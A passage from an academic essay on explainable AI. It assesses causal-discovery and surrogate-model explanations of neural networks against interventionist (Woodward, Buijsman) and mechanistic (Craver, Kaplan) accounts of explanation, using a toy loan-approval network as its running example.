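The circle in the third edge marks something the data cannot determine. If the eight types of loan applicant are equally common, the three inputs are unrelated to each other and each is related to the decision. FCI would then draw a circle-and-arrow edge from each input to the decision. Even with unlimited records, it would identify three possible causes and no definite one, because a hidden factor affecting both income and the decision would produce the same pattern.

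Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 artificial images containing vertical bars (V), circles (C), horizontal bars and rectangles. The outcome Y that the network had to predict depended only on V and C:

P(Y = 1) = σ(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C).

This gives the outcome a probability of 38 per cent with neither shape, 78 per cent with a circle, 88 per cent with a vertical bar and 98 per cent with both. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the outcome without affecting it. The network reached 81 per cent accuracy on test images. The researchers then left circles out of Z, to imitate an expert who forgets a relevant feature. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and put a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the output. That arrow is a sign that something is missing from Z, but *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*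 (2026) points out that detecting a hidden common cause need not identify it.

The true causes in this test are causes of Y, and Sani and colleagues had to assume that the network's output had the same causes. The assumption is reasonable here because the network's accuracy was close to the maximum possible given the probabilities above, about 81.4 per cent. But they also had the program that drew the images, so they could have tested the assumption directly by adding a rectangle to an image and rerunning the network.

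### Birds and chest X-rays

The first real dataset contained photographs of birds. Sani and colleagues grouped the species into nine classes, trained a network that classified 86.57 per cent of test images correctly, and condensed 312 yes/no labels into 26 features. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each feature as a cause or possible cause. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most consistently.

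The second dataset had 239 chest X-rays, about half from pneumonia patients, with seven features taken from the text of radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled versions of the data, the features most consistently identified as possible causes of the network's output were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia. However, they had picked the healthy images from reports with no findings, so all seven features should be 0 for those images. The outputs of any classifier that separated the two groups fairly well would therefore correlate with the more common findings, whatever it responded to in the images.

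Nobody knows the true causal graph for either network. Sani and colleagues say so, and describe their favourable view of the results as subjective.

They also compared their graphs with two popular feature-importance methods. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one shifts it. Both highlighted regions of the image, such as the bird's body or much of the lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same region, so highlighting the wing doesn't show which one mattered. The graphs have a real advantage here, mainly because FCI received 26 features that people had already named, while LIME and SHAP received pixels. Running an importance method on those same 26 features would have been a better test of what the causal search adds.

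### How the search can go wrong

FCI assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because two influences happen to cancel out. This assumption is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.

The loan network shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose that low debt and a stable job are independent within each income group, and that 20 per cent of applicants with a high income have each, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Applicants with a high income need at least one of the two, so their chance of approval is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The others need both, so their chance is 0.6² = 0.36. Because approval is equally common in the two groups, FCI deletes the edge between income and the decision. Debt is still related to both income and the decision, which now appear unrelated to each other, so FCI points arrowheads at debt from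 both sides. The decision cannot cause debt, so the edge between them becomes a double-headed arrow. The same happens with the job. FCI would conclude that none of the three inputs affects the decision, although they are the only inputs the network uses.

Exact cancellation is rare, but Salgado and colleagues note that approximate cancellation can cause errors in conditional independence tests when samples are modest. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that FCI's reliability depends strongly on the accuracy of these tests.

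Features that determine one another cause a similar problem, and Sani and colleagues exclude them by assumption. In the bank's files where income and low debt always go together, neither feature adds information once the other is known, so FCI may delete both edges.

FCI allows for missing features, whereas the older PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause. Under that assumption, an edge between rectangles and the output in the shapes experiment without circles could only mean that rectangles affect the output.

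Neither algorithm can correct wrong labels. If the wing-shape labels contain mistakes, holding the label fixed does not hold the wing shape fixed. Any feature that tends to accompany wing shape will then stay associated with the output and may look like a cause.

### What "inner workings" would require

Sani and colleagues call their graph an "intentionally coarse approximation" of the prediction process, but think it is useful because it captures some of the network's "inner workings". They reason that an accurate bird classifier would probably represent traits such as wing shape internally.

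For that to be true, the network would need an internal state that varies with wing shape, and changing that state would have to change the output as the graph predicts. The method tests neither condition, because it uses only labels and outputs. The two loan networks, one with a single hidden unit and the other with a unit for each pair of inputs, always make the same decisions, so the method gives them the same graph. If wing shape does affect the output, it must do so through the network's internal units, but the effect could be spread across many units that respond to edges and textures, with no single unit corresponding to wing shape.

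*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system. Sani and colleagues' graph could serve as a surrogate for questions about what is in the image, but answering questions about the network's inner workings requires a model that includes the network's units.

### A causal model made of filters

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a model of this kind for image networks in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*. The units in these networks include filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image. The network's design makes every filter in one layer a direct cause of every filter in the next, so Narendra and colleagues did not have to search for the model's arrows.

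The researchers had to simplify the equations, so they reduced each filter's response from a grid of numbers to a single number, the square root of the sum of the squares. They then used linear regression to predict each filter's number from those of the previous layer. They also set a random 10 per cent of a layer's filters to zero and recorded the effect on later layers, so that the regressions would reflect interventions too.

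As a check, they used the chain of regressions in place of the network to classify a standard set of small photographs. If the accuracies of the network and the regressions were measured on the same images, the difference between them is the smallest share of images that the two could have classified differently.

| Network | Network accuracy | Causal model accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
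| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.8% |
| LeNet 5 | 70.6% | 83.0% | 12.4% |
| ResNet 32 | 92.4% | 72.7% | 19.7% |

Narendra and colleagues call these results satisfactory, but only VGG19's causal model could be a close match. LeNet 5's causal model outperforms the network it is meant to describe, so it must behave differently. A cruder version, which reduced each filter to a 0 or a 1, did worse than random guessing overall, even though its individual equations were up to 98.7 per cent accurate on average. Small errors in each layer can add up over a deep network, and one bit per filter may discard too much information.

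The paper then ranks VGG19's filters by how much zeroing each one reduces the causal model's accuracy. The obvious test of this ranking is to zero the same filters in VGG19 itself, which requires no retraining, but the paper doesn't report this test.

### Decisions that depend on how the inputs affect each other

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, combined a causal model of the world with a predictor's decisions. Their system, LEWIS, gives each feature X two main scores, which compare a better value x with a worse value x′:

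necessity = Pr(refused if X had been x′, given X = x and approval)

sufficiency = Pr(approved if X had been x, given X = x′ and refusal).

In the loan example, three types of refused applicant lack a high income, and a high income would get two of them approved. If all types are equally common and the inputs don't affect each other, the sufficiency of a high income is 2/3. If instead people whose income rises always pay off their debts, all three types would be approved and the sufficiency would be 1, although the network is the same.

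LEWIS therefore needs a diagram of how the inputs affect each other, and the accuracy of its scores depends on the accuracy of the diagram. Galhotra and colleagues took most of their diagrams from earlier papers. To calculate exact scores from past records, LEWIS also needs data on enough other variables to rule out hidden common causes, and it assumes that a better input value never turns an approval into a refusal. On artificial data with known answers, the scores stayed within 5 per cent of the truth under moderate violations of this last assumption.

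*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) shows how the causal diagram affects which features count as causes, using a network that rates bank customers' risk. For one customer, income by itself counts as a cause of the high-risk rating if the diagram includes its effects on other features. If the inputs are treated as independent, income counts only in combination with another feature. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses causal discovery to find the relationships between features, which avoids drawing a diagram by hand but introduces errors from the discovery process.

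An applicant who wants to know what to do next has good reason to prefer LEWIS's scores to ones that ignore these effects. On the artificial data, age and sex influenced the decision only through savings and the state of the applicant's bank account, and LEWIS credited them with that indirect influence. Galhotra and colleagues rightly see this as an advantage for detecting discrimination. But an engineer could easily misread the scores, because a feature can score highly even if the network never receives it.

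### Concepts wrapped around a network

*DiConStruct* (2024) learns human-readable concepts together with a structural causal model over them, which is fitted to a black box's scores. The concepts that directly affect the score must account for the black box's behaviour completely, a much stronger requirement than Sani and colleagues impose.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, freeze a trained network up to its last hidden layer. They add a component that converts this layer into labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller, and a new output stage that receives only the concepts. Extra training terms penalise any influence from absent concepts. On the aircraft task, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5 per cent of the measured effect on the output. In an earlier wrapper that recognised its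 concepts almost as accurately, they accounted for 50.0 per cent, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts, since two are present at any time. Recognising a concept correctly therefore does not show that the output depends on it.

The method is sensitive to bad labels. In robustness tests, corrupting 10 per cent of the labels reduced the share carried by the concepts present from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy at recognising concepts.

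Rountree and colleagues state that all these effects belong to the wrapper. The original network had a different output stage, which may have used information that no concept captures. On a driving task, the new wrapper's squared error in reproducing expert actions was 0.0419, against 0.0015 for the earlier one, although both could drive the track. The causal model describes a new network that shares most of its layers with the original, and it explains the original only as far as the two work alike.

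### Watching a network and changing it

Causal discovery was designed for settings where experiments are expensive or impossible, but most networks are easy to experiment on. Changing the loan network's input from (1,1,0) to (0,1,0) changes its output from approval to refusal, which establishes that income affects the decision. FCI could not establish this even from unlimited records in which every kind of applicant was equally common.

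An arrow learned from observation is weaker evidence because it depends on faithfulness, accurate tests and suitable features. Even when all three conditions are met, observational data can't settle every causal question. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) describes hidden structures that produce the same independence patterns as a direct causal relation, and uses interventional data to help distinguish them.

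Sani and colleagues accept that simulated interventions may be more informative, and their own examples support this. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When users recoloured the hand, the label changed to "monocular". Researchers also compared the same photographs of skin with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting made a commercial network more likely to diagnose cancer.

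Such experiments don't require access to the network's weights. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from an image, submits the edited image to the classifier and records how the scores change. Sani and colleagues' approach still has an advantage for auditors who cannot submit new inputs and have only a log of past predictions.

A fitted structural causal model may also help where nobody can edit the input cleanly. Adding fluid to an X-ray realistically means changing everything the fluid would change and nothing else. Erasing the pattern on a bird's wing may blur the wing's outline, and the classifier may respond to the blur. In that case the edit was not an intervention on the pattern alone, and the change in output is weak evidence about whether the pattern matters.

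## Explanation as answers to what-if questions: the interventionist test

Fitted trees and fitted causal models both predict how a network's decision would change if its inputs changed, and some of these predictions are right. On the interventionist account, something is an explanation because it makes correct predictions of this kind. Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* sets out the conditions that determine how many of these predictions must be correct, and about which changes.

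The explanandum is the fact that a variable Y has the value y. A candidate explanation consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. X can be one variable or a group of them. The candidate is minimally explanatory if and only if:

1. the explanation and the explanandum are true, or approximately true;
2. according to G, Y takes the value y under an intervention that sets X to x;
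3. some intervention would change X from x to another value and thereby change Y, and G correctly gives the new value of Y.

A barometer reading does not explain a storm, because it fails the third condition: moving the needle does not change the weather. The conditions are deliberately weak, since G may contain errors and needs to be right about only one case with a different outcome.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapted these conditions to black boxes (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence). Let b be the black box and X₁ the actual input. G explains the output b(X₁) if

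G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε,

and if there is at least one other input X₂ for which

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε and b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁).

Here ε is a margin of error that the researcher chooses, but yes/no decisions don't need one. The two-of-three rule correctly gives approval for the applicant (1,1,0) and refusal for (1,0,0), so it explains her approval.

The relevant dependence is between the program's input and its output, and it can run in the opposite direction to causation in the world. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

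### Which tools produce explanations

Decision trees pass this test almost automatically. Wherever a split leads to different outputs, the branch not taken includes a case with a different output. Rule sets usually pass too, though sometimes only when several rules are taken together. An m-of-n rule that approves applicants who meet at least m of n conditions may not specify what happens to the rest, but another rule in the set normally does.

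Saliency maps highlight the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. Buijsman denies that they explain the output, because they show which pixels matter but not how. A similar map for the applicant (1,1,0) might highlight income and debt, but it would not show her that losing either one means refusal. The maps are still useful for finding faults. If a classifier meant to detect tanks responds mainly to the sky, the developer can see that something is wrong without a full explanation.

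A single counterfactual has the opposite fault, because it gives a changed outcome but no generalisation. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an explanation could take the form "if these variables had had these other values, the score would have been different". Buijsman objects that such a statement only helps if it suggests a sensible rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and somebody says the window would have survived if the Earth had had a different mass. With enough extra mass the ball would have hit the ground first, but a listener who doesn't know this learns almost nothing. Image classifiers produce similar puzzles. One labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

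Even an ordinary counterfactual can suggest the wrong rule. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant (1,0,0) that it would have approved her if her debt had been low. She might conclude that low debt is necessary, which (1,0,1) disproves, or sufficient, which (0,1,0) disproves.

LORE, a program that Guidotti and others introduced in 2018, comes closer to giving an explanation. It produces a rule for the actual decision and separate counterfactual rules. In Buijsman's example, the first rule is that the black box refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and the counterfactual rule is that it would approve an income above 900. Neither rule covers incomes between 800 and 900, and no single generalisation includes both the refusal and the approval. Buijsman therefore does not count LORE's output as an explanation, but allows that a user might be able to reconstruct a suitable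 generalisation from it.

This verdict seems too strict. Buijsman lets the rules in an extracted rule set jointly supply counterfactual cases, and LORE's rules could do the same. The gap between 800 and 900 makes the explanation less complete, but the minimal definition requires only one correct case with a different output.

### Testing the income rule

The one-split tree "approve if x1 = 1" shows how much the minimal definition lets through. The table compares it with the loan network.

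| Applicant (x1, x2, x3) | Network | Tree | Buijsman's condition | Does changing x1 alone reverse the network's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | refuse | refuse | met | no |
| (0,0,1) | refuse | refuse | met | yes |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | refuse | met | yes |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | approve | not met | no |
| (0,1,1) | approve | refuse | not met | no |
| (1,0,1) | approve | approve | met | yes |
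| (1,1,0) | approve | approve | met | yes |
| (1,1,1) | approve | approve | met | no |

The tree and the network both approve the applicant (1,1,1) and both refuse (0,0,0), so the tree meets Buijsman's condition. But the tree implies that she would have been refused without a high income, while the network would still have approved her as (0,1,1). For (1,1,0), the tree gives the right answer when only x1 changes, because both models refuse (0,1,0).

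Whether the tree satisfies Woodward's original conditions for (1,1,1) depends on what X is. If X is income, the only available intervention sets x1 to 0 and leaves debt and job unchanged, and the tree predicts the wrong result. If X is all three inputs together, an intervention can set them to (0,0,0), and the tree predicts the right result. Woodward allows both choices. With the second, the tree can satisfy the conditions by correctly predicting a refusal that losing low debt and a stable job helped cause.

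Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a related problem with Galileo's law of free fall, h = at², which relates the height of a fall to its duration. They alter the law to

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at².

If the object actually fell from h₀, the altered law is correct about that fall and about falls from heights h₁, …, hₙ, where the added product is zero. It is wrong about falls from the heights in between. They conclude that the altered law explains nothing, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They therefore require a generalisation to hold for all interventions, within some neighbourhood of the actual values, that change the outcome.

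On yes/no inputs, one could measure distance by the number of answers changed. The tree then fails for (1,1,1), because it is wrong about (0,1,1), one step away. It is also wrong about (1,0,0), one step from (1,1,0), so it fails for that applicant too if the neighbourhood covers all three inputs. It explains her approval only if the explanation is confined to income. That seems fair, provided whoever offers the tree states this limit, because the tree correctly predicts what would happen if she lost her high income but wrongly implies that her debt doesn't matter.

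Using a better variable, the number n of favourable answers, avoids the problem. "The network approved her because n was 3 rather than 1" is correct whichever two answers change. A variable that recorded only whether an applicant had any favourable answers would be too coarse, since setting it to "yes" could lead to either decision. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about the total water a plant receives in a season. Pouring it all on the last day has a very different effect from spreading it out, so a generalisation about weekly amounts would be better.

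### Causes and parts of causes

No single change to the answers of applicant (1,1,1) would reverse her approval, which also raises a question about causes. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, uses Woodward's definition of a direct cause. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or its probabilities, while the other variables stay fixed. For this applicant, none of the three inputs is by itself a direct cause of the approval.

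Baron solves this by letting one variable stand for several inputs. If income and debt form a single variable, an intervention can change both while the job stays fixed. The input becomes (0,0,1), which the network rejects, so income and debt are jointly a cause, and each is part of a cause.

As worded, this definition is too broad. Suppose the application form also asked for a telephone number, which the network ignored. For (1,1,0), changing income and the telephone number together would reverse the decision, so the telephone number would count as part of a cause. We can exclude it by requiring that no smaller group of inputs would reverse the decision.

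Baron asks whether a method that produces counterfactuals always identifies a genuine cause, and whether it always identifies all of them. The standard method always identifies a genuine cause, because any change of inputs that reverses the output reveals at least a joint cause. But it can miss some causes, because it searches for the smallest such change. For (1,1,0), losing either the high income or the low debt leads to refusal. If the distance measure treats a change of income as larger than a change of debt, the method reports only debt, although income is equally a cause.

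A dishonest bank could exploit this. Baron imagines one whose distance measure always places changes in race further away than changes in income, savings or debt. Race would then never appear in the explanations, even if it affected the decision, and a rejected applicant would lose a ground for contesting the decision.

Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes they could make. The first list could take a great deal of computation. Twenty inputs can form 1,048,575 different groups, and many groups have a large number of possible values to try. He leaves open whether this is feasible.

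### Depth and the lookup table

A complete list of inputs and outputs passes the minimal test for every input, provided the outputs are not all the same. For the loan network, this list is the eight-row table. With 30 yes/no inputs, it would have more than a billion rows, too many for anyone to learn much from. Buijsman accepts that such a list meets the definition but argues that it is a poor explanation because it lacks depth. An explanation gains depth by using more abstract variables, having more breadth and being more accurate.

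The standard example of abstraction is a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red. But an explanation can be too abstract. One could say that the pigeon pecked because it met something stimulating, defined as a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to part of its brain. This covers every case but explains the scarlet card worse. Buijsman therefore follows the philosopher Thomas Blanchard in also asking for specificity, which excludes alternatives that played no part in the case being explained.

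The two-of-three rule is more abstract than the eight-row table, but both answer the same what-if questions about the inputs. Buijsman values abstraction mainly because it lets an explanation cover more counterfactual cases correctly. The table already covers all eight cases, so the preference for the rule must have another reason. Buijsman mentions the view that abstraction is valuable in itself. He also mentions ease of understanding, but leaves it out because it is hard to define without strong empirical evidence.

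A better reason comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that details can be irrelevant once a coarser variable is known. Once n is fixed, the loan decision doesn't depend on which answers are favourable. A reader can see this directly from the rule but has to compare rows to find it in the table.

Breadth is more controversial. Buijsman thinks that a generalisation gains depth if it applies to more than one black box. Hitchcock and Woodward disagree. They think an explanation gets deeper by showing more of what the outcome depends on. Newton's laws explain a fall more deeply than Galileo's law because they also show how it depends on the planet's mass and radius. Covering other systems adds no depth by itself. They imagine two neural circuits, one present in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. In their view, generalisations about the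 first circuit are not deeper just because they apply to more animals.

Their position seems right for the loan example. The two-of-three rule also fits the network with a hidden unit for each pair of inputs, but we learn nothing new from this about what the first network's decisions depend on.

Buijsman's best example of breadth is an explanation of why an image classifier recognised a fish called the tench by the fingers of the person holding it. The training photographs nearly always showed tench in somebody's hands, and training tends to pick up irrelevant features that correlate strongly with the right answer. The same explanation applies to many classifiers, including one that rejects women for engineering jobs. It is also deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it adds the training data as a variable, which developers can change by including photographs of tench without fingers.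 Räz similarly argues that contrasts should cover different models and different data as well as different inputs.

Accuracy can conflict with the other criteria. Buijsman suggests that a small tree may explain more than a larger one that is somewhat more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a simple equation fitted to water and fertiliser may predict a plant's height better than a deeper theory of growth. None of them says how much accuracy is worth giving up, so the criteria cannot settle whether the one-split tree, at 75 per cent fidelity, gives a deeper explanation than the five-split tree, at 100 per cent. The larger tree seems clearly better here because it is still easy to read, but the choice could be much harder with a realistic network.

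### What people learn from rules and examples

Buijsman also cites user experiments in support of generalisations. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) and Lim and Dey (2013) found that people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they received the rules behind its output, or the rules showing why it had not given a different one.

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations of a system's decisions. A typical rule was that the system would have advised a normal dose of insulin if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. Participants in the example condition saw two counterfactual cases for each decision, with the most relevant variable highlighted. Participants who received rules were significantly better than those who received no explanation at identifying the factor behind a decision, but no better at predicting the system's behaviour. Those who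 received examples were no better at either task. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered only one decision.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people explanations that divided the credit for individual predictions among the inputs. People generalised from these to the whole system, typically incorrectly.

The evidence against isolated cases is stronger than the evidence for rules. Van der Waa and colleagues found that rules gave no benefit in predicting what a system will do in a new case, a task close to answering a what-if question. Their rules were themselves counterfactual statements, so the experiment doesn't neatly separate generalisations from counterfactuals, but it fits Buijsman's view that a rule covering a single decision is a shallow explanation.

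These results are about what people take away from an explanation, whereas Woodward's conditions apply to the explanation itself. A correct tree could satisfy every condition and still confuse its readers, and a user could find the income rule easy to apply but make confident, incorrect predictions with it.

### How the output arises and why

Watson also worked on Woodward's account with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Their explanation game (2021) is a formal framework for explaining a model's outputs. Buijsman adopts the same definition of explanation but objects that their framework covers only local explanations of one model at a time.

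Watson and Floridi also noticed that popular tools use a contrast the user didn't choose. LIME and SHAP often compare an output with the model's average output. If all eight types of applicant are equally common, the loan network's average is 0.5, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. A refused applicant is more likely to ask why she wasn't approved than why her result was below 0.5. Buijsman recommends stating the contrast for both the input and the output. Räz, however, denies that every explanation is contrastive.

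*Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* criticises both the explanation game and Buijsman's account. It argues that they aim to explain how an algorithm generates an output but fall short on questions about why. It identifies two unresolved issues: which dependence relations are explanatory, and whether an explanation has to be true.

The income rule supports the first part of this criticism, because it meets Buijsman's condition for the applicant (1,1,1) without identifying what her approval depends on. Requiring the rule to be correct about changes to the variables it names, with everything else held fixed, would remove this failure but would not answer every why-question. An applicant who learns that she needed two favourable answers may then ask why the network has that threshold, and a surrogate fitted to the finished network contains no information about how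 the network was trained.

### Networks as mathematics

Buijsman's later work, *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that the computer running a network contains causes and effects, but the network itself does not. On this view, changing an input is not strictly an intervention with effects, although we have treated it as one so far. A trained model is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many different computers can carry out. If a faulty chip makes the bank's computer approve (0,0,0), the loan network still refuses that applicant.

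Buijsman still keeps most of the interventionist account. The output still depends on the input, and Woodward's conditions for an intervention still make sense without the word "cause". A researcher can set an input directly, so that it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. The change affects the output only through the function, and the researcher can make sure that it isn't linked to changes elsewhere in the model.

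Other writers still use causal language. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems whose internal causal relationships we know completely, although tracing every operation doesn't give people an intelligible answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists can count a computational explanation as causal if it correctly describes how interventions on inputs change the outputs.

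The same entry reports a proposal by Woodward that supports the opposite conclusion. An explanation may be non-causal if we can change the factor it cites but the outcome follows from that factor mathematically. The bridges of Königsberg are the usual example. The city could add or remove a bridge, but whether a walk can cross every bridge exactly once follows mathematically from the layout. The loan network looks similar, because somebody can alter an application but the decision then follows by arithmetic.

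For deciding whether a surrogate explains, this dispute matters less than it might seem. The two-of-three rule gives the same correct answers whether or not we call the dependence causal, and Hitchcock and Woodward allow for non-causal explanations that answer what-if questions. The dispute matters more for the direction of explanation. A cause explains its effect and not the reverse, but equations can be solved in either direction. Whenever the loan network's hidden unit is above 0,

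h = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, and therefore x3 = h + 1 − x1 − x2.

The second equation lets us calculate whether an applicant has a stable job from h and her other two answers, but h does not explain why she has or lacks one.

One proposed solution is that inputs determine outputs but outputs don't determine inputs. The input (1,1,0) guarantees approval, while approval is compatible with four different applicants. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that filling in enough detail can remove this difference, and Buijsman adds that tools for generating counterfactuals do this. Given a distance measure, they can return a single nearest input. If the measure treats a change of job as smaller than a change of income, the nearest approved applicant to (0,1,0) is (0,1,1). By that measure, if the network had approved her, she would have had a stable job, but the decision still doesn't explain her employment.

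Buijsman's own solution relies on the order in which a program runs. The loan network computes h from the inputs and the decision from h. Overwriting h during a run can change the decision but leaves the inputs unchanged, and overwriting the decision does not change h. Timing alone would not be enough, because a computer might calculate the three hidden units of the other loan network one after another even though none of them uses another's value. The direction has to come from which values each step uses, and Buijsman also describes the dependence this way.

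This reintroduces causes, because Buijsman allows the asymmetry to rest on the causal steps in the computers that run the program. So the claim that networks are mathematical objects changes less about explaining individual outputs than it first appears.

The solution does not cover every explanation. A well-known theorem shows that a scoring system cannot satisfy three common standards of fairness between two groups all at once, except in special cases such as when the groups have the same base rates. This can explain why a loan program that meets one standard fails another. But no program carries out the theorem as a step, so the order of execution cannot show why the explanation runs from the theorem to the program. Buijsman concludes that different explanations of machine learning probably get their direction from different sources.

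## Explanation by parts and their organisation: the mechanistic test

The five-split loan tree correctly answers every what-if question about an applicant's three inputs. A mechanist can accept this and still deny that the tree explains how the network decides, because the tree may reach its answers by steps the network never takes. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) mentions an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses machine built from a children's construction set. The machine plays as a competent person would, but nobody thinks a plan of its gears explains how people play.

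Craver calls a model phenomenally adequate when its outputs are close enough to the target's for the purpose at hand. For a surrogate, this means high fidelity. He argues that a model can be phenomenally adequate without explaining anything, and that the difference has practical consequences. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, seven chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut, which kept the peanut away from the trap. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over, even though the trap was now on top and could not catch anything. They seem to have learned a rule about where to insert the stick without understanding the trap.

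### Taking a system apart and rebuilding it

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) is about how scientists find mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the earliest clear statement of the new mechanism. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) applies the book's approach to neural networks, using decomposition, localisation and recomposition.

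Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or what it does into simpler operations. We could decompose the loan network's behaviour into counting the favourable answers and comparing the count with two. Localisation then assigns each operation to a part. Here the hidden unit does the counting, since it adds up the inputs, and the final step does the comparing. The same assignment would be wrong for the other loan network, which has a hidden unit for each pair of inputs. No unit there adds up all three inputs, so no single unit does the counting.

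A part that is active during a task may have little to do with performing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of blood flow, which increases while people perform mental tasks. That alone doesn't mean that changes in blood flow explain how people perform them.

Recomposition means building a working model from the parts and operations identified. Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat this stage as optional, but it is a useful check, because a list of correct parts can still omit something about how they work together.

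### A prize-winning model that did not explain

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal. The equations predict the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, and the effects of various experimental interventions. Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for this work but insisted that the equations were only an empirical description.

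During the pulse, the cell's membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. In the equation for the sodium current, one variable is cubed and multiplied by another. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively imagined three particles that move to let sodium through and a fourth that can block it. But they chose two variables because these fitted the curves more easily than one, and they wrote that equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well.

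Craver uses this history to distinguish several kinds of model:

- A phenomenal model describes only the pattern of inputs and outputs.
- A how-possibly model proposes parts and activities that would produce the pattern, without good evidence that they exist. The four particles are an example.
- A mechanism sketch describes some real parts but has gaps. In 1952, researchers knew that ions crossed the membrane but not how the membrane let them through.
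- A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that really produce the phenomenon.

Bertil Hille and others later proposed that the ions pass through protein channels with gates. For years, prominent scientists at conferences asked anyone who used the word "channel" to state that they were making no claim about mechanism. Scientists accepted the channels as parts only after researchers had isolated them, worked out their chemical sequences, blocked them with drugs and recorded from them one at a time.

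Craver also warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a gap look like an explanation. People often use the same words to describe neural networks. The claim that a layer "encodes wing shape" is a placeholder until somebody specifies which states of the layer vary with wing shape and what later layers do with those states.

### Mapping the loan tree onto the network

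Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turn these distinctions into a test. A model explains a phenomenon, instead of redescribing it, only if it is plausible that its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and that the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, argues that computational models of the brain explain only to the extent that they describe mechanisms, however accurate their predictions are.

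The following table applies the test to the five-split tree that starts with income.

| Split | Who reaches it | Its role in the tree | What the network does with this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High income? | everyone | selects the next split | adds x1 to the sum |
| 2. Low debt? | applicants with a high income | "yes" leads straight to approval | adds x2, and adds x3 as well |
| 3. Low debt? | applicants without a high income | "no" leads straight to refusal | the same as for split 2 |
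| 4. Stable job? | high income, high debt | settles the decision | adds x3 to the sum |
| 5. Stable job? | no high income, low debt | settles the decision | the same as for split 4 |

The tree's predictions about inputs are right because its inputs and final decision correspond to the network's, but its intermediate steps have no counterparts in the network. When an applicant reaches split 2, the tree has already checked her income and found it high. No part of the network corresponds to whether x1 has been checked, because the hidden unit combines all three inputs at once. The tree also has two debt splits and two job splits, whereas the network has a single connection for each input. The tree's leaves do not match the values of h either. The leaf for applicants with a high income and low debt includes one with h = 1 and one with h = 2, and the applicants with h = 1 are spread over three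 leaves.

The network's definition doesn't specify an order for adding the inputs, though a computer running the network has to use one. If the computer starts with x1, there is a moment when it has dealt only with income. Even so, it always adds the job before comparing anything, whereas the tree sometimes skips the job.

The tree is therefore at most a how-possibly model. A loan officer could follow its steps and make exactly the same decisions as the network, so someone who had seen only those decisions might reasonably suspect that the network works this way. Anyone who can read the weights can rule that out. The tree can still be used to summarise the decisions, provided nobody presents it as more than a summary.

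### What would pass

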